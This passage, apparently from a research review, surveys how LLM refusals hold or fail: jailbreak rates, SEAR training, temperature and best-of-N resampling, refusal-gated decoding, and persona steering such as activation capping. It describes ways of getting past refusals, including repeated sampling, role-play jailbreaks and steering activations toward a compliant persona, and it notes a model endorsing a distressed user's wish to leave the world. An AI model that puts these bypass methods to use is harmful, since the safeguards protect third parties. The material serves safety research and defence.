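The evidence therefore suggests that single answers don't leak more, apart from a small rise on malicious requests about illicit activity. The graders judged each answer separately, so the evidence doesn't show what happens when someone combines several permitted answers. The OpenAI team describes jailbreaks that start with a legitimate-looking general discussion and gradually push for working details. A model that answers the opening questions gives the attacker a starting point that a flat refusal would not.

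### Figures on jailbreaks

The safe-completion experiments had no separate jailbreak test, but OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document released with the model, reports one. OpenAI inserted known jailbreaks into harmful requests and measured how often the answers broke its policies. The table converts the published scores into the percentage of unsafe answers. OpenAI compares GPT-5 Main, the faster version of the model, with GPT-4o.

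| Type of request | GPT-5 Thinking | o3 | GPT-5 Main | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 0.5% | 1.5% | 6.6% | 6.3% |
| Violence | 0.1% | 0.8% | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Abuse, disinformation and hate | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.2% | 1.9% |
| Sexual content | 0.5% | 0.9% | 3.3% | 3.9% |

Moving away from flat refusals didn't visibly make these jailbreaks easier. GPT-5 Thinking did slightly better than o3 in every category, and GPT-5 Main did slightly worse than GPT-4o in three of four. OpenAI describes both pairs as roughly equal. The reasoning models already scored close to perfect on this test, which leaves little room to detect a difference. An attacker who studied safe completions might also find a weakness that older jailbreaks don't exploit.

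Another test in the system card used harder, longer conversations that resembled real use. GPT-5 Main gave significantly fewer unsafe answers than GPT-4o to requests about violent and non-violent crime, which OpenAI attributes to safe completions. It did significantly worse on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation. OpenAI researchers read the sexual exploitation answers and judged the violations to be of low severity, much like the milder failures in the controlled experiment.

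These figures describe models from August 2025. GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, held up in FAR.AI's security test. That is stronger evidence than results on a set of known jailbreaks, but the test covered all of the model's protections, so it can't isolate the effect of training.

### Letting a model explore unsafe reasoning

Safe-completion training scores only the final answer, not the reasoning before it. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) go further and reward a model for considering harmful ideas before it gives a safe answer. They call this method Safety Exploration through Adversarial Reasoning (SEAR).

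Kim and Kumar start from the claim that models often reason about safety without using that reasoning to decide anything. They gave four open-weight reasoning models 1,000 harmful requests. The reasoning usually stayed safe throughout, as though refusal were already settled. When the reasoning turned harmful, the answers tended to become more harmful too. Kim and Kumar argue that a model should be able to examine a dangerous reading of a request and then reject it, much as it can try a wrong step in a mathematics problem and correct itself. On an ambiguous request, this might let the model find the harmless reading and answer it.

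For a harmful request, SEAR gives separate rewards to the reasoning z and the answer y:

r_h(z) = min(m(z), 0.3)

r_s(y) = 1 − m(y)

m is the highest harm score that OpenAI's Moderation API, an automated content checker, gives the text. The first reward rises as the reasoning becomes more harmful, up to a cap of 0.3, and the second rises as the answer becomes safer. On harmless requests, the model gets its reward for being helpful and not refusing. The usual KL penalty also applies.

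Applying the sum of the two rewards to the whole response failed. The model soon learned to give safe answers, and could then gain more reward only by making its reasoning more harmful. The harmful reasoning spread to harmless requests and made the answers less helpful. Kim and Kumar then ignored responses whose answers were already fully safe, but this made the reasoning less harmful than before, because safe reasoning and safe answers tend to occur together. They succeeded by applying the first reward only to the reasoning tokens and the second only to the answer tokens.

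SEAR makes the model practise recovering from harmful beginnings, which Qi and colleagues noted are rare in ordinary safety training. It adds variety to the reasoning, while the final decision is meant to stay predictable.

### SEAR's results, and what they leave open

Kim and Kumar trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters and averaged the weights of four training runs. They measured its defence rate against two automated attacks on HarmBench requests, and its compliance rate on harmless but alarming-looking requests from XSTest, FORTRESS and a third benchmark, FalseReject. They combined the two rates into a quadratic mean:

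score = √((defence² + compliance²) / 2)

| Training | Combined score | Lowest value either rate could have |
|---|---|---|
| SEAR | 0.930 | 85% |
| Both rewards applied to the whole response | 0.910 | 81% |
| TARS-7B, an earlier and larger safety-trained model | 0.909 | 81% |
| Reward for a safe answer only | 0.892 | 77% |

The last column follows from the score, since neither rate can exceed 100%. It shows that SEAR was reasonably good at both resisting attacks and answering harmless requests. The score is a weak measure of balance, because a model that refused everything would get 0.71, more than one that managed 70% on both. It also doesn't show how much of SEAR's lead came from fewer false refusals and how much from better defence.

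In a further test, a model that no longer refused requests wrote the first few sentences of harmful reasoning, and the model under test had to continue from there. The table shows safety scores for the final answers to two sets of harmful requests, where 1 is the safest score.

| Model | ClearHarm | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|
| SEAR | 0.901 | 0.815 |
| Both rewards applied to the whole response | 0.894 | 0.798 |
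| Reward for a safe answer only | 0.869 | 0.769 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, a general-purpose model | 0.610 | 0.677 |

SEAR did best on both sets, but the model rewarded only for safe answers had most of the same lead over Qwen3. Exploring harmful reasoning added a further 0.03 to 0.05. The Moderation API scored these answers and had also supplied the training reward, so SEAR may have learned to give some unsafe answers that the API misses. The competing models in the middle rows were trained against the same API, so comparing SEAR with them is fairer than comparing it with Qwen3.

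SEAR also moves the leakage problem from the answer to the reasoning. In one published example, the model works through a plan to blackmail someone before it refuses. A company can hide its model's reasoning from users, but anyone who runs an open-weight model can read it, so a safe final answer offers little protection in that case. A test that grades only the answer would also miss the harmful reasoning.

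Two other methods reward the opposite behaviour. *SAVeR²* (2026) gives half of its reasoning reward for identifying every key risk in a request and the other half for keeping the reasoning free of harmful content. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) rewards a model more the earlier it recognises harmful intent, and multiplies this reward by a score for the safety of the reasoning as a whole. Both would penalise the blackmail example. SEAR is designed to give the model practice at recovering once an attacker has pushed its reasoning off course, and these two methods would give it less of that practice.

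A developer can also improve a model's refusals without changing which requests it refuses. *ALTSTEER* (2026) does this by steering refusals towards explanations and safe alternatives. This should avoid most of the risk of partial compliance, but it can't help a user whose harmless request the model refuses.

### OpenAI's revised Model Spec

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told the model to follow instructions except in specific categories that require "refusal or safe completion".

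On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. Minimising harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of an action, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most other rules remain defaults that users and developers can change.

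In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and found that the absolute prohibitions did not change, nor did the basic order of authority among OpenAI, developers and users. The revision is therefore not a general relaxation of refusals. Under its expanded guidance on ambiguous requests, a model should look for evidence of what the person wants, ask when it needs to, and offer safer alternatives. Mowshowitz objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and teach little about hard cases. Dual-use requests are among the hardest, because following the user's apparent intent can conflict with minimising harm.

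Under the revised Spec, models should also draw on context such as past conversations and memories. Genuine context could raise d′ by helping a model distinguish between two people who send the same words, for instance if earlier chats show that one of them runs licensed firework displays. But an attacker can invent a professional background to get more detail from a model that gives more to apparent professionals. Safe-completion training limits this risk by judging the safety of the answer, however innocent the user seems. The Spec describes intended behavior, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

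## How random sampling affects whether a refusal holds

Training sets how likely a model is to refuse a request, but in ordinary use the model's response is sampled at random. A user who sends the same harmful request twice can therefore get a refusal and then an answer. A higher sampling temperature makes the model less reliable at refusing requests it usually refuses, and each repeat gives the user another chance at an answer.

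### What temperature does to a refusal

Before a model picks a token, it gives every token i in its vocabulary a score, zᵢ. The temperature T controls how those scores become probabilities:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A higher temperature T flattens the probabilities because it shrinks the gaps between token scores. As T approaches 0, the highest-scoring token gets all the probability, which is greedy decoding. The ratio of any two tokens' probabilities at temperature T is their ratio at temperature 1 raised to the power 1/T.

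Suppose a model can begin its answer in only two ways, and at temperature 1 it begins with a refusal 99% of the time. The odds of a refusal are 99 to 1. Raising the temperature to 2 takes the square root of those odds, which lowers them to about 9.95 to 1 and the probability of a refusal to about 91%. The table shows this case and two variations.

| Temperature | Refusal usual, one alternative | Refusal usual, 100 equally rare alternatives | Refusal unusual, one alternative |
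|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.99% | over 99.99% | 6% |
| 1 | 99% | 99% | 20% |
| 1.5 | 96% | 82% | 28% |
| 2 | 91% | 50% | 33% |

When a refusal has a 99% probability and 100 rare tokens share the remaining 1%, the refusal's probability falls to 50% at temperature 2, because each rare token becomes more likely relative to the refusal. Most of the rare tokens wouldn't begin a harmful answer. Some would begin a differently worded refusal, and others would lead to nonsense.

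To avoid nonsense, developers often discard improbable tokens before the draw. Top-p sampling, a common method, keeps only the most probable tokens that together reach a set share of the probability, such as 95%. If the software applies the temperature first, this cutoff removes the harmful opening from the two-option example at temperature 1, because the refusal alone exceeds 95%, and the model always starts with the refusal. At temperature 2 the refusal has only 91%, so the harmful opening stays in the draw and is sometimes chosen.

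If the model usually complies with a request, however, a higher temperature makes it refuse more often, as the last column shows. The effect on a whole test therefore depends on how many of its requests the model usually refuses.

These examples cover sampling one token, but a real answer requires sampling many, and temperature affects each one. The first few tokens matter most because safety training acts mainly on them, although a model can start with an unusual token and still refuse.

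### How repeated requests add up

If each answer has a probability ρ of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in N draws is

1 − (1 − ρ)^N

If a model has a 2% chance of complying each time it answers a request it usually refuses, the chance that it complies at least once is about 18% over ten answers and 87% over 100. This calculation assumes that the answers are independent and that the chance of complying stays the same. Those assumptions are reasonable when a user sends an identical prompt in separate conversations, but not when each attempt builds on the last answer.

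Even with independent draws, an average ρ doesn't predict how many requests in a test will eventually get a harmful answer. Suppose the average is 2%. If every request has a 2% chance per draw, ten draws per request will produce at least one harmful answer for about 18% of requests. If a tenth of the requests have a 20% chance and the rest have none, the figure is about 9%. If the model always answers 2% of the requests and never answers the others, the figure stays at 2% regardless of the number of draws.

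Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe this variation with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for probabilities between 0 and 1. They show that for large N the share of requests that get at least one harmful answer is approximately

1 − C × N^(−α)

where α and the constant C depend on the shape of the curve. A smaller α means that more requests have a ρ close to 0, so extra draws add less. With α = 0.4, for example, making ten times as many draws leaves about 40% as many requests unbroken. From 100 jailbreak attempts per request, the method predicted the attack success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler estimate. The ranking of attacks can also change with N. One attack on GPT-4.1-mini succeeded less often than another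 on the first attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth.

### How often refusals flip

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often a model's decision changes when only the sampling changes. The study used 876 plainly worded harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench. Four models each answered every request 20 times, using four temperatures from 0 to 1.0 and five random seeds (the numbers that start the random draws). Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance.

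Larsen's stability index is the share of a request's 20 answers that have the most common label. A request with 15 refusals and 5 partial answers scores 0.75, and Larsen calls any request below 0.8 unstable. The flip rate is the share of requests with more than one label among their 20 answers.

| Model | Average stability index | Flip rate | Unstable requests | Answers that refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
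| Gemma 3 12B | 0.965 | 18.4% | 6.7% | 78.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.944 | 27.3% | 10.4% | 79.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.938 | 27.7% | 11.8% | 92.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.938 | 26.3% | 12.0% | 81.3% |

Qwen 3 refused most often but had one of the two lowest stability scores, while Gemma refused least often and was the most stable. A high refusal rate therefore doesn't guarantee consistent decisions.

Many flips were between refusing and partly complying, so not every flip is a safety failure. When Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, the average flip rate fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. The measured rate also depends on the judge. For the two models that a second judge also labelled, it fell from 26.8% to 17.5% when Larsen kept only the answers on which both judges agreed.

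Across runs that differed only in their seed, the average flip rate was 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.0. Greedy decoding, used at temperature 0, involves no random draw, but its output can still vary because graphics processors can add the same numbers in a different order from run to run, and a tiny rounding difference can change which token ranks first. Some flips also came from the judge, which gave different labels to identical answers. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports another experiment with greedy decoding in which only 12% to 58% of responses were identical across runs and the refusal verdict flipped in 1.0% to 4.3% of cases.

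Instability was concentrated in requests where it is unclear what counts as harmful. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and found 112 about copyrighted material, such as requests for passages from books. Their average stability index was 0.568, 89.3% of them were unstable, and the model complied 45.9% of the time. The 15 requests about self-harm had an index of 0.990, and none was unstable. Copyright requests didn't account for all the instability, since 22% of the 118 hacking requests were also unstable.

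### What a single test misses

Most safety benchmarks sample one answer per question. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen found that the label of one randomly chosen answer matched the majority label of all 20 for 92.5% of requests. Using three answers raised agreement to 95.1%, and using ten raised it to 97.8%. Larsen also compared single answers with the majority label over five seeds at a fixed temperature. They agreed 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.0.

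Agreement with the majority is a suitable standard for estimating a model's typical behaviour, but a weak one for security. If a model refuses a request in 18 of 20 draws, the majority label is a refusal. Yet at that rate, someone who asks ten times has about a 65% chance of getting at least one answer that isn't a refusal. Rare failures take many more draws to find, and a tester needs 149 draws for a 95% chance of seeing one that occurs in 2% of answers.

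Larsen's data also show that many requests that succeed through repetition succeed often, rather than only on rare attempts. In 454 of the 3,504 combinations of request and model (13%), at least one of the 20 answers fully complied. For half of those 454, Larsen calculated that a user would need two attempts or fewer on average, which implies that the model complied about half the time or more. In these cases, the model hasn't reliably learned to refuse the request, and a lower temperature could even make it comply more consistently.

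### When a higher temperature doesn't bring more harm

Decisions became less stable as the temperature rose, but Larsen found the lowest compliance rate, 3.0%, at temperature 1.0. Larsen suggests that the answers may have become less coherent and so failed to address the request, but the study can't confirm this because none of its three labels covers incoherent text. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) did check for incoherence in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*. For Qwen2.5-7B, which Larsen also tested, they found that only 0.1% of samples at temperature 1.0 were incoherent or unclassifiable. But unlike Larsen, they discarded improbable tokens before each draw.

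Another explanation is that raising the sampling temperature makes a model refuse more of the requests it usually answers. These extra refusals could outnumber the extra answers to requests it usually refuses. The model can then comply less on average while switching more often between answering and refusing the same request.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) also found that temperature had little overall effect. Four models answered about 90 prompts in 18 risk categories, with 20 to 100 answers per prompt depending on the temperature. Between temperatures 0 and 0.8, the failure rate changed little for GPT-4o, Gemma 3N E4B and Qwen 2.5 7B, but fell from about 8% to 3% for GPT-OSS-20B.

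Most of that fall must have come from fewer incoherent answers, which Broadwater counted as failures, so it doesn't show that randomness made the model safer. In the main test at temperature 0, GPT-OSS-20B gave incoherent answers 6.1% of the time, harmful ones 1.3% of the time, and answers that merely lacked an explicit refusal 0.5% of the time. The last two add up to less than 2%, so they could account for less than half of a drop of about 5 points.

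The same broad definition affects Gemma's results. Its failure rate at temperature 0 was 19.5%, but only 5.4% of its answers were harmful. Broadwater labeled the other 14.1% as not explicitly refusing, a category that included answers that offered a safe alternative without saying no. A model trained to give safe completions could score badly on this measure without giving harmful help.

Broadwater's results are good evidence that moderate temperatures don't necessarily raise a model's average failure rate. They are weaker evidence about higher temperatures or about the worst response among many samples. In a separate calibration test, which went up to temperature 1.0, Gemma's failure rate rose slightly, from 5.5% to 7.6%.

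### Missing refusals and usable harmful answers

An answer that doesn't refuse may still be useless to someone seeking harmful help. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* shows how large the gap between not refusing and giving useful harmful help can be. It tested Llama 2-7B-Chat on 50 harmful requests without any jailbreak, drawing 100 answers to each at temperature 0.8. It counted a request as broken if any of its answers succeeded, using several ways to judge success.

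| Way of judging success | Requests with at least one success in 100 answers |
|---|---|
| No stock refusal phrase | 100% |
| A classifier trained on human preferences | 80% |
| A language model that checks whether the answer is specific and convincing | 50% |
| Informal reading by one of the researchers | about 42% |

With a single answer per request, the model scored 0% on all three automated measures. Repeated sampling alone therefore exposed a real weakness, but counting every answer without a refusal phrase as a success made it look more than twice as large. Some of the extra "successes" were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request.

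Taking the best of many answers also magnifies a judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags 0.5% of safe answers, it will flag at least one of 100 safe answers about 39% of the time. The manual check suggests that such mistakes don't explain most of the 50% result, though the person who did it used subjective criteria. A 0.7% chance of failure per answer would be enough to produce that result, since about half of the requests would then fail at least once in 100 draws.

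Howard and colleagues sampled responses at temperature 2.0 to requests that a model had answered harmlessly under greedy decoding, and only 0.7% to 1.4% of the samples were harmful. The main risk from random sampling therefore lies in requests that the model would otherwise refuse.

### Refusals at high temperatures

Temperatures as high as 2.0 were once impractical because they made the text incoherent. Newer methods of discarding improbable tokens keep it mostly coherent, so developers can use high temperatures for brainstorming and fiction. Howard and colleagues tested how sampling this way affects refusals in seven open-weight models with roughly 2 to 27 billion parameters. They used 2,650 prompts from JailbreakBench, XSTest and WildJailbreak. About half of the prompts were harmful, and none used jailbreak techniques.

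The researchers first recorded which prompts each model refused under greedy decoding, then sampled ten answers to every prompt at each of three temperatures. Three safety classifiers voted on whether each answer was a refusal. In a check on 50 answers, the vote matched the majority of three human readers on 45 (90%), and the classifiers wrongly counted the other five as refusals.

At temperature 1.0, which Janiak and colleagues also used to compare training methods, the models kept between 94.0% and 99.7% of their greedy refusals, depending on the model and the set of prompts. At temperature 2.0, they kept 91.9% on average and 84.0% in the worst case. Over ten draws at temperature 1.0, between 3.2% and 17.2% of the prompts that a model refused greedily got at least one coherent answer that wasn't a refusal. At 2.0, the range was 14.5% to 38.2%.

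These failures cluster on certain prompts. In Qwen2.5-7B, 6.2% of samples for harmful prompts were coherent non-refusals at temperature 2.0. If every prompt had the same chance of producing one, 47% would do so at least once in ten draws. The actual figure for all the prompts that the model refused was 25%, so the chance of failure was high for some refusals and low for many others.

Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 2.0 changed the wording of Qwen's refusals much more than how often it refused. The share of samples that opened with a known refusal phrase fell from 72.5% to 47.3%. The share that refused in any form fell only from 95.6% to 92.5%, and part of that drop came from incoherent text.

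A refusal may be easier to break when sampling changes its opening words. Howard and colleagues examined a component of Qwen's activations that is associated with refusal. It was active at 56% of the first four token positions when a sample repeated the greedy opening, but at only 26% when a sample opened with a differently worded refusal. The component may partly track the stock phrases themselves, so this doesn't prove that a reworded refusal is easier to break.

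Raising the sampling temperature is also a poor way to reduce false refusals. Switching Gemma-4-E4B from greedy decoding to temperature 2.0 increased the share of harmless WildJailbreak prompts it answered from 88.3% to 89.7%, but reduced the share of harmful ones it refused from 85.0% to 78.6%.

### Checking for a refusal before sampling

Refusal-gated decoding, the method that Howard and colleagues propose, uses greedy decoding for refusals and random sampling for everything else. It works in four steps:

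1. The model begins a greedy answer to the prompt, which the user doesn't see.
2. After each token, the software compares the text with a list of known refusal openings.
3. If the text no longer fits any of them, the software discards it and samples a new answer from the original prompt at the chosen high temperature.
4. If the text continues to fit, the model completes the greedy refusal and the user receives it.

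The list combines common refusal phrases with openings learned from each model's own answers. Howard and colleagues added a learned opening only if at least 98% of the training answers that began with it were refusals. The software discards the greedy text before it samples a new answer, so a story written after the check has the same range of possibilities as one written without it.

At temperature 2.0, the model kept 98.3% of its greedy-decoding refusals with the method, up from 91.9% without it. The table shows how often a prompt refused under greedy decoding got at least one coherent non-refusal in ten samples.

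| Model | Ordinary sampling, temperature 1.0 | Ordinary sampling, temperature 2.0 | Refusal-gated decoding, temperature 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.2% | 25.1% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.9% | 20.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14.2% | 28.4% | 6.3% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 10.5% | 20.3% | 4.7% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 16.9% | 38.2% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 6.8% | 14.5% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 15.6% | 2.0% |

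In every model, refusals held better at temperature 2.0 with the check than at temperature 1.0 without it. When the model didn't refuse a prompt, the check typically delayed the answer by only 2.2% to 4.3%, because it usually ended after one to three tokens and the software reused its work on the prompt. Writing a full greedy answer first would have nearly doubled the time.

A faster version predicts the refusal from the model's activations at the end of the prompt, before the model writes anything. When the prediction is confident, the software skips the check, which cuts the delay to at most 0.5%. Overall, this version kept refusals about as well as the slower one, doing slightly better in some models and slightly worse in others.

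Developers could instead have a safety classifier screen each prompt and use greedy decoding for any that it flags. Two such classifiers kept a similar share of refusals, but on JailbreakBench they also flagged between 40% and 77% of the prompts that the model was willing to answer. Greedy decoding removed the variety that the high temperature was meant to provide for those prompts. Refusal-gated decoding kept ordinary sampling for at least 98.1% of the prompts that the model was willing to answer.

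### What the check can't catch

The method depends on predictable wording. In Qwen2.5-7B, the check failed to recognise 20.3% of greedy refusals at temperature 2.0, compared with 2.5% in Llama-3.1-8B. Most of the missed answers changed the subject, criticised the request or declined in words that weren't on the list. Only about 4% began by agreeing and then declined. When the check misses a refusal, the model usually declines again when it samples, but the method no longer protects that refusal.

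This conflicts with the training methods that reduce false refusals by varying or removing stock phrases. A model that learned to explain, without apologizing, what is wrong with a request would often pass the check as though it had complied. The version that reads activations might handle such a model better because it doesn't need a particular phrase, but Howard and colleagues didn't test one.

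Refusal-gated decoding also can't add refusals that the model lacks. Under greedy decoding, the seven models refused only 73.7% to 88.3% of the harmful WildJailbreak prompts, and the method changed those rates by at most 3 percentage points. If a jailbreak gets the model to start answering under greedy decoding, the check lets the request through to ordinary sampling. The method preserves false refusals too. At temperature 2.0, its answer rate on harmless prompts was 0.2 to 8.1 percentage points lower than that of ordinary sampling, because random draws sometimes overturn a mistaken refusal.

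Almost all the evidence comes from small open-weight models. The exceptions are GPT-4o, in Broadwater's study, and GPT-4.1-mini, in the comparison of repeated attacks. Howard and colleagues turned off reasoning in the models that support it. A company that serves a model can limit the temperature, cap repeated requests and screen the answers, but anyone who runs the weights can remove such controls, including a refusal check.

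Screening can greatly reduce the risk from repeated sampling. If a filter catches 90% of harmful answers at random, a 2% chance of a harmful answer per draw falls to 0.2%, and the chance over ten draws falls from 18% to 2%. But if the filter always misses one kind of harmful answer, a persistent user can keep sampling until the model produces one of that kind.

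## How roles and personas weaken or strengthen refusals

A persona is the character a model speaks as, either its default assistant or a role given in the prompt. A role changes which answers are likely, whereas random sampling selects among the likely answers. Some personas make a model answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, and others make it refuse more. To find out why, researchers compare a model's activations when it receives harmful requests with its activations when it changes persona.

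### Finding directions by subtraction

At each layer, Llama-3.1-8B represents every token as a list of 4,096 numbers, which mark a point in a space with that many dimensions. To find a direction for some behaviour, researchers run the model on two sets of prompts that differ in that behaviour, average the activations for each set and subtract:

v = average(h | set A) − average(h | set B)

For a refusal direction, set A contains harmful requests and set B contains harmless ones. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) used 450 of each and recorded the activations at the last token before the answer. For a persona direction, set A contains instructions to show a trait and set B contains instructions to show its opposite.

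Averaging cancels much of what varies within each set, such as the topics of the requests, but keeps every consistent difference between the sets. Harmful requests differ from harmless ones in more ways than whether the model refuses them, so researchers test a direction by changing the activations along it and watching what the model does. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) found that amplifying the direction their classifier used to detect harm didn't control refusals, whereas amplifying the simple difference of averages did.

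If v has length 1, the projection ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far an activation h lies along it. Besides steering with v, researchers can project it out, which removes whatever part of h lies along it:

h′ = h − ⟨h, v⟩v

If v is (1, 0) and h is (3, 4), the projection of h onto v is 3, and projecting out v leaves (0, 4). Researchers compare two directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if the directions are identical, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

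### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) applied this subtraction to the default assistant. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, such as consultant, pirate and ghost, and answer 240 questions in each. A judge model picked out the responses that were fully in character. The Assistant Axis is the default assistant's average activation minus the average for these roles.

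A separate analysis found that, in all three models, the roles differed most along an axis running from fantastical or theatrical characters to ones such as reviewer and analyst. The default assistant was almost at the analysts' end. When Lu and colleagues steered two base models towards the assistant end, the models more often described themselves as therapists or consultants. Chat training therefore seems to build the assistant partly out of helpful human characters that the model had already learned from web text.

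Role-based jailbreaks get the model to play a character other than the assistant. Lu and colleagues tested three models on 1,100 combinations of a harmful question and a persona likely to answer it. Depending on the model, 65.3% to 88.5% of the responses were harmful, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the model received the question alone. Some of the harmful responses express extremist or hateful views in character but contain no practical instructions, so these rates aren't directly comparable with those from HarmBench.

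Steering the models towards the assistant end made harmful responses much rarer. Refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models, because the models usually still engaged with the question and gave a harmless answer. Steering away from the assistant raised the jailbreak rate a little.

In one conversation, a prompt told Qwen to play a broker of inside information, and its activations started far from the assistant end. They moved further away when the user asked about the character's background and back toward it when the user asked for ordinary explanations. Qwen answered the earlier harmful questions in every run, but after enough ordinary explanations, it refused the next one in half of the runs.

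Distance from the assistant only partly predicts whether a model will give harmful answers. Lu and colleagues had Qwen answer an unrelated question in one of the 275 roles and then asked it a harmful one, using 2,750 openings and 440 harmful questions. The further the first response lay from the assistant end, the more often the second was harmful, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. Responses near the assistant end were very rarely followed by harmful ones. Distance thus accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation, and the character matters too. An angel and a demon lie about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

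### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues used the axis to build a defence called activation capping, which stops the activations from moving too far from the assistant:

h′ = h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis and τ is the lowest projection allowed, set near the assistant's typical value. The formula raises any projection below τ to τ and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, with v = (1, 0) and τ = 5, the activation (3, 4) becomes (5, 4), while (6, 4) stays the same.

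In Qwen and Llama, capping cut harmful responses to the role-based jailbreaks by nearly 60%, without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. At the jailbreak rates above, between a quarter and just over a third of the attacks would still succeed. Lu and colleagues chose the best of many settings using these same tests, so the results may somewhat overstate how well capping works. None of the four capability tests measured how well the models play a role or how often they refuse harmless requests.

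Capping can also help when nobody is attempting a jailbreak. In simulated conversations, the models stayed close to the assistant end when they helped with coding or writing, but drifted away when users disclosed emotional distress or pressed the models about their consciousness. In one case, Llama drifted until it endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. When the researchers replayed the same messages with capping, the model acknowledged the distress and suggested that the user contact other people.

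These conversations lasted at most 15 turns, and much longer ones may cause drift even in coding. *ContextEcho* (2026) reports persona drift in long coding sessions across 23 models from 10 organisations, mostly in how the models described themselves and in their tone. Compacting the conversation didn't reliably reverse the drift. This drift isn't necessarily harmful, but it shows that the default persona can be unstable in models newer than the three Lu and colleagues tested.

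A cap set in English may not suit other languages. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, extracted the axis from Qwen3-32B in 31 languages. Two separate English extractions had a cosine similarity of 0.969, but the other languages' similarity to English ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. In all 30 other languages, the model's ordinary assistant state fell below the English threshold, so an English cap would alter even normal responses, especially in languages with little training text.

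### A compliant persona

The assistant might also stay in character but become more compliant. Zhong and Li extracted a direction for a compliant persona in two smaller models and added it while the models answered 313 harmful requests. They sorted the outputs into refusals, compliant answers and degenerate text, which was incoherent or contained only fragments of harmful information. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

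| Change to the activations | Refused | Complied | Degenerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| Compliant persona added | 1.6% | 42.2% | 56.2% |
| Persona added, then projected out at the same layer | 96.8% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Persona added, then projected out at a later layer | 85.9% | 10.2% | 3.8% |
| Persona added, then a random direction projected out at that later layer | 1.6% | 44.4% | 54.0% |

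The compliant persona nearly eliminated refusals, cutting them by about 96 percentage points, but more than half of the resulting outputs were degenerate, so compliant answers rose by only 41 points. Even that rise may overstate the harm. The safety classifier Llama Guard 3 rated 41.9% of the outputs unsafe, but a stricter judge, which checks whether an output gives useful help with a harmful request, counted only 7.0% as successful attacks.

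Projecting out the persona direction restored refusals almost completely, to 96.8%. However, Zhong and Li did this at the same layer where they had added the persona, so the second step largely cancelled the first. Projecting it out at a later layer is a better test, because by then the model has processed the change. Refusals still recovered to 85.9%, compared with 1.6% when they removed a random direction instead. This is good evidence that the lost refusals depended on the persona direction.

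Zhong and Li also added the refusal direction back. This did not restore refusals at an earlier layer, but at two later layers it raised the refusal rate to 65.5%. They conclude that the model still computes a signal to refuse and that the persona stops it from shaping the answer. The earlier-layer result is hard to interpret because Llama Guard 3 rated 98.1% of the outputs unsafe, while the stricter judge counted 0.8% as successful attacks.

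The effect was weaker in Qwen2.5-7B, where the persona cut refusals from 69.0% to 31.9% and projecting it out at the same layer restored them to 67.1%. A quarter of this model's outputs were degenerate before any change.

The word "persona" may also overstate what the experiment shows. The researchers derived the direction from instructions to be compliant and from questions that demanded plain facts without warnings, so it may represent a general readiness to comply more than a character with a history and a voice.

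### When the harm signal fades before the answer

*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, August 2026) studied roles assigned by an ordinary prompt. It paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form, then placed both in the same role-play. Across four open-weight models and two sets of requests, refusal rates for harmful requests ranged from 41.0% to 99.4% without role-play and were at most 10.4% with it.

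They measured how much of the difference between harmful and harmless requests survived the role-play:

ρ = ⟨δ, r⟩ / ‖r‖²

Here r is the difference between the average activations for plain harmful and plain harmless requests, δ is the same difference under role-play, and ‖r‖ is the length of r. A score of 1 means role-play leaves the difference along r at full strength, and 0 means role-play removes it.

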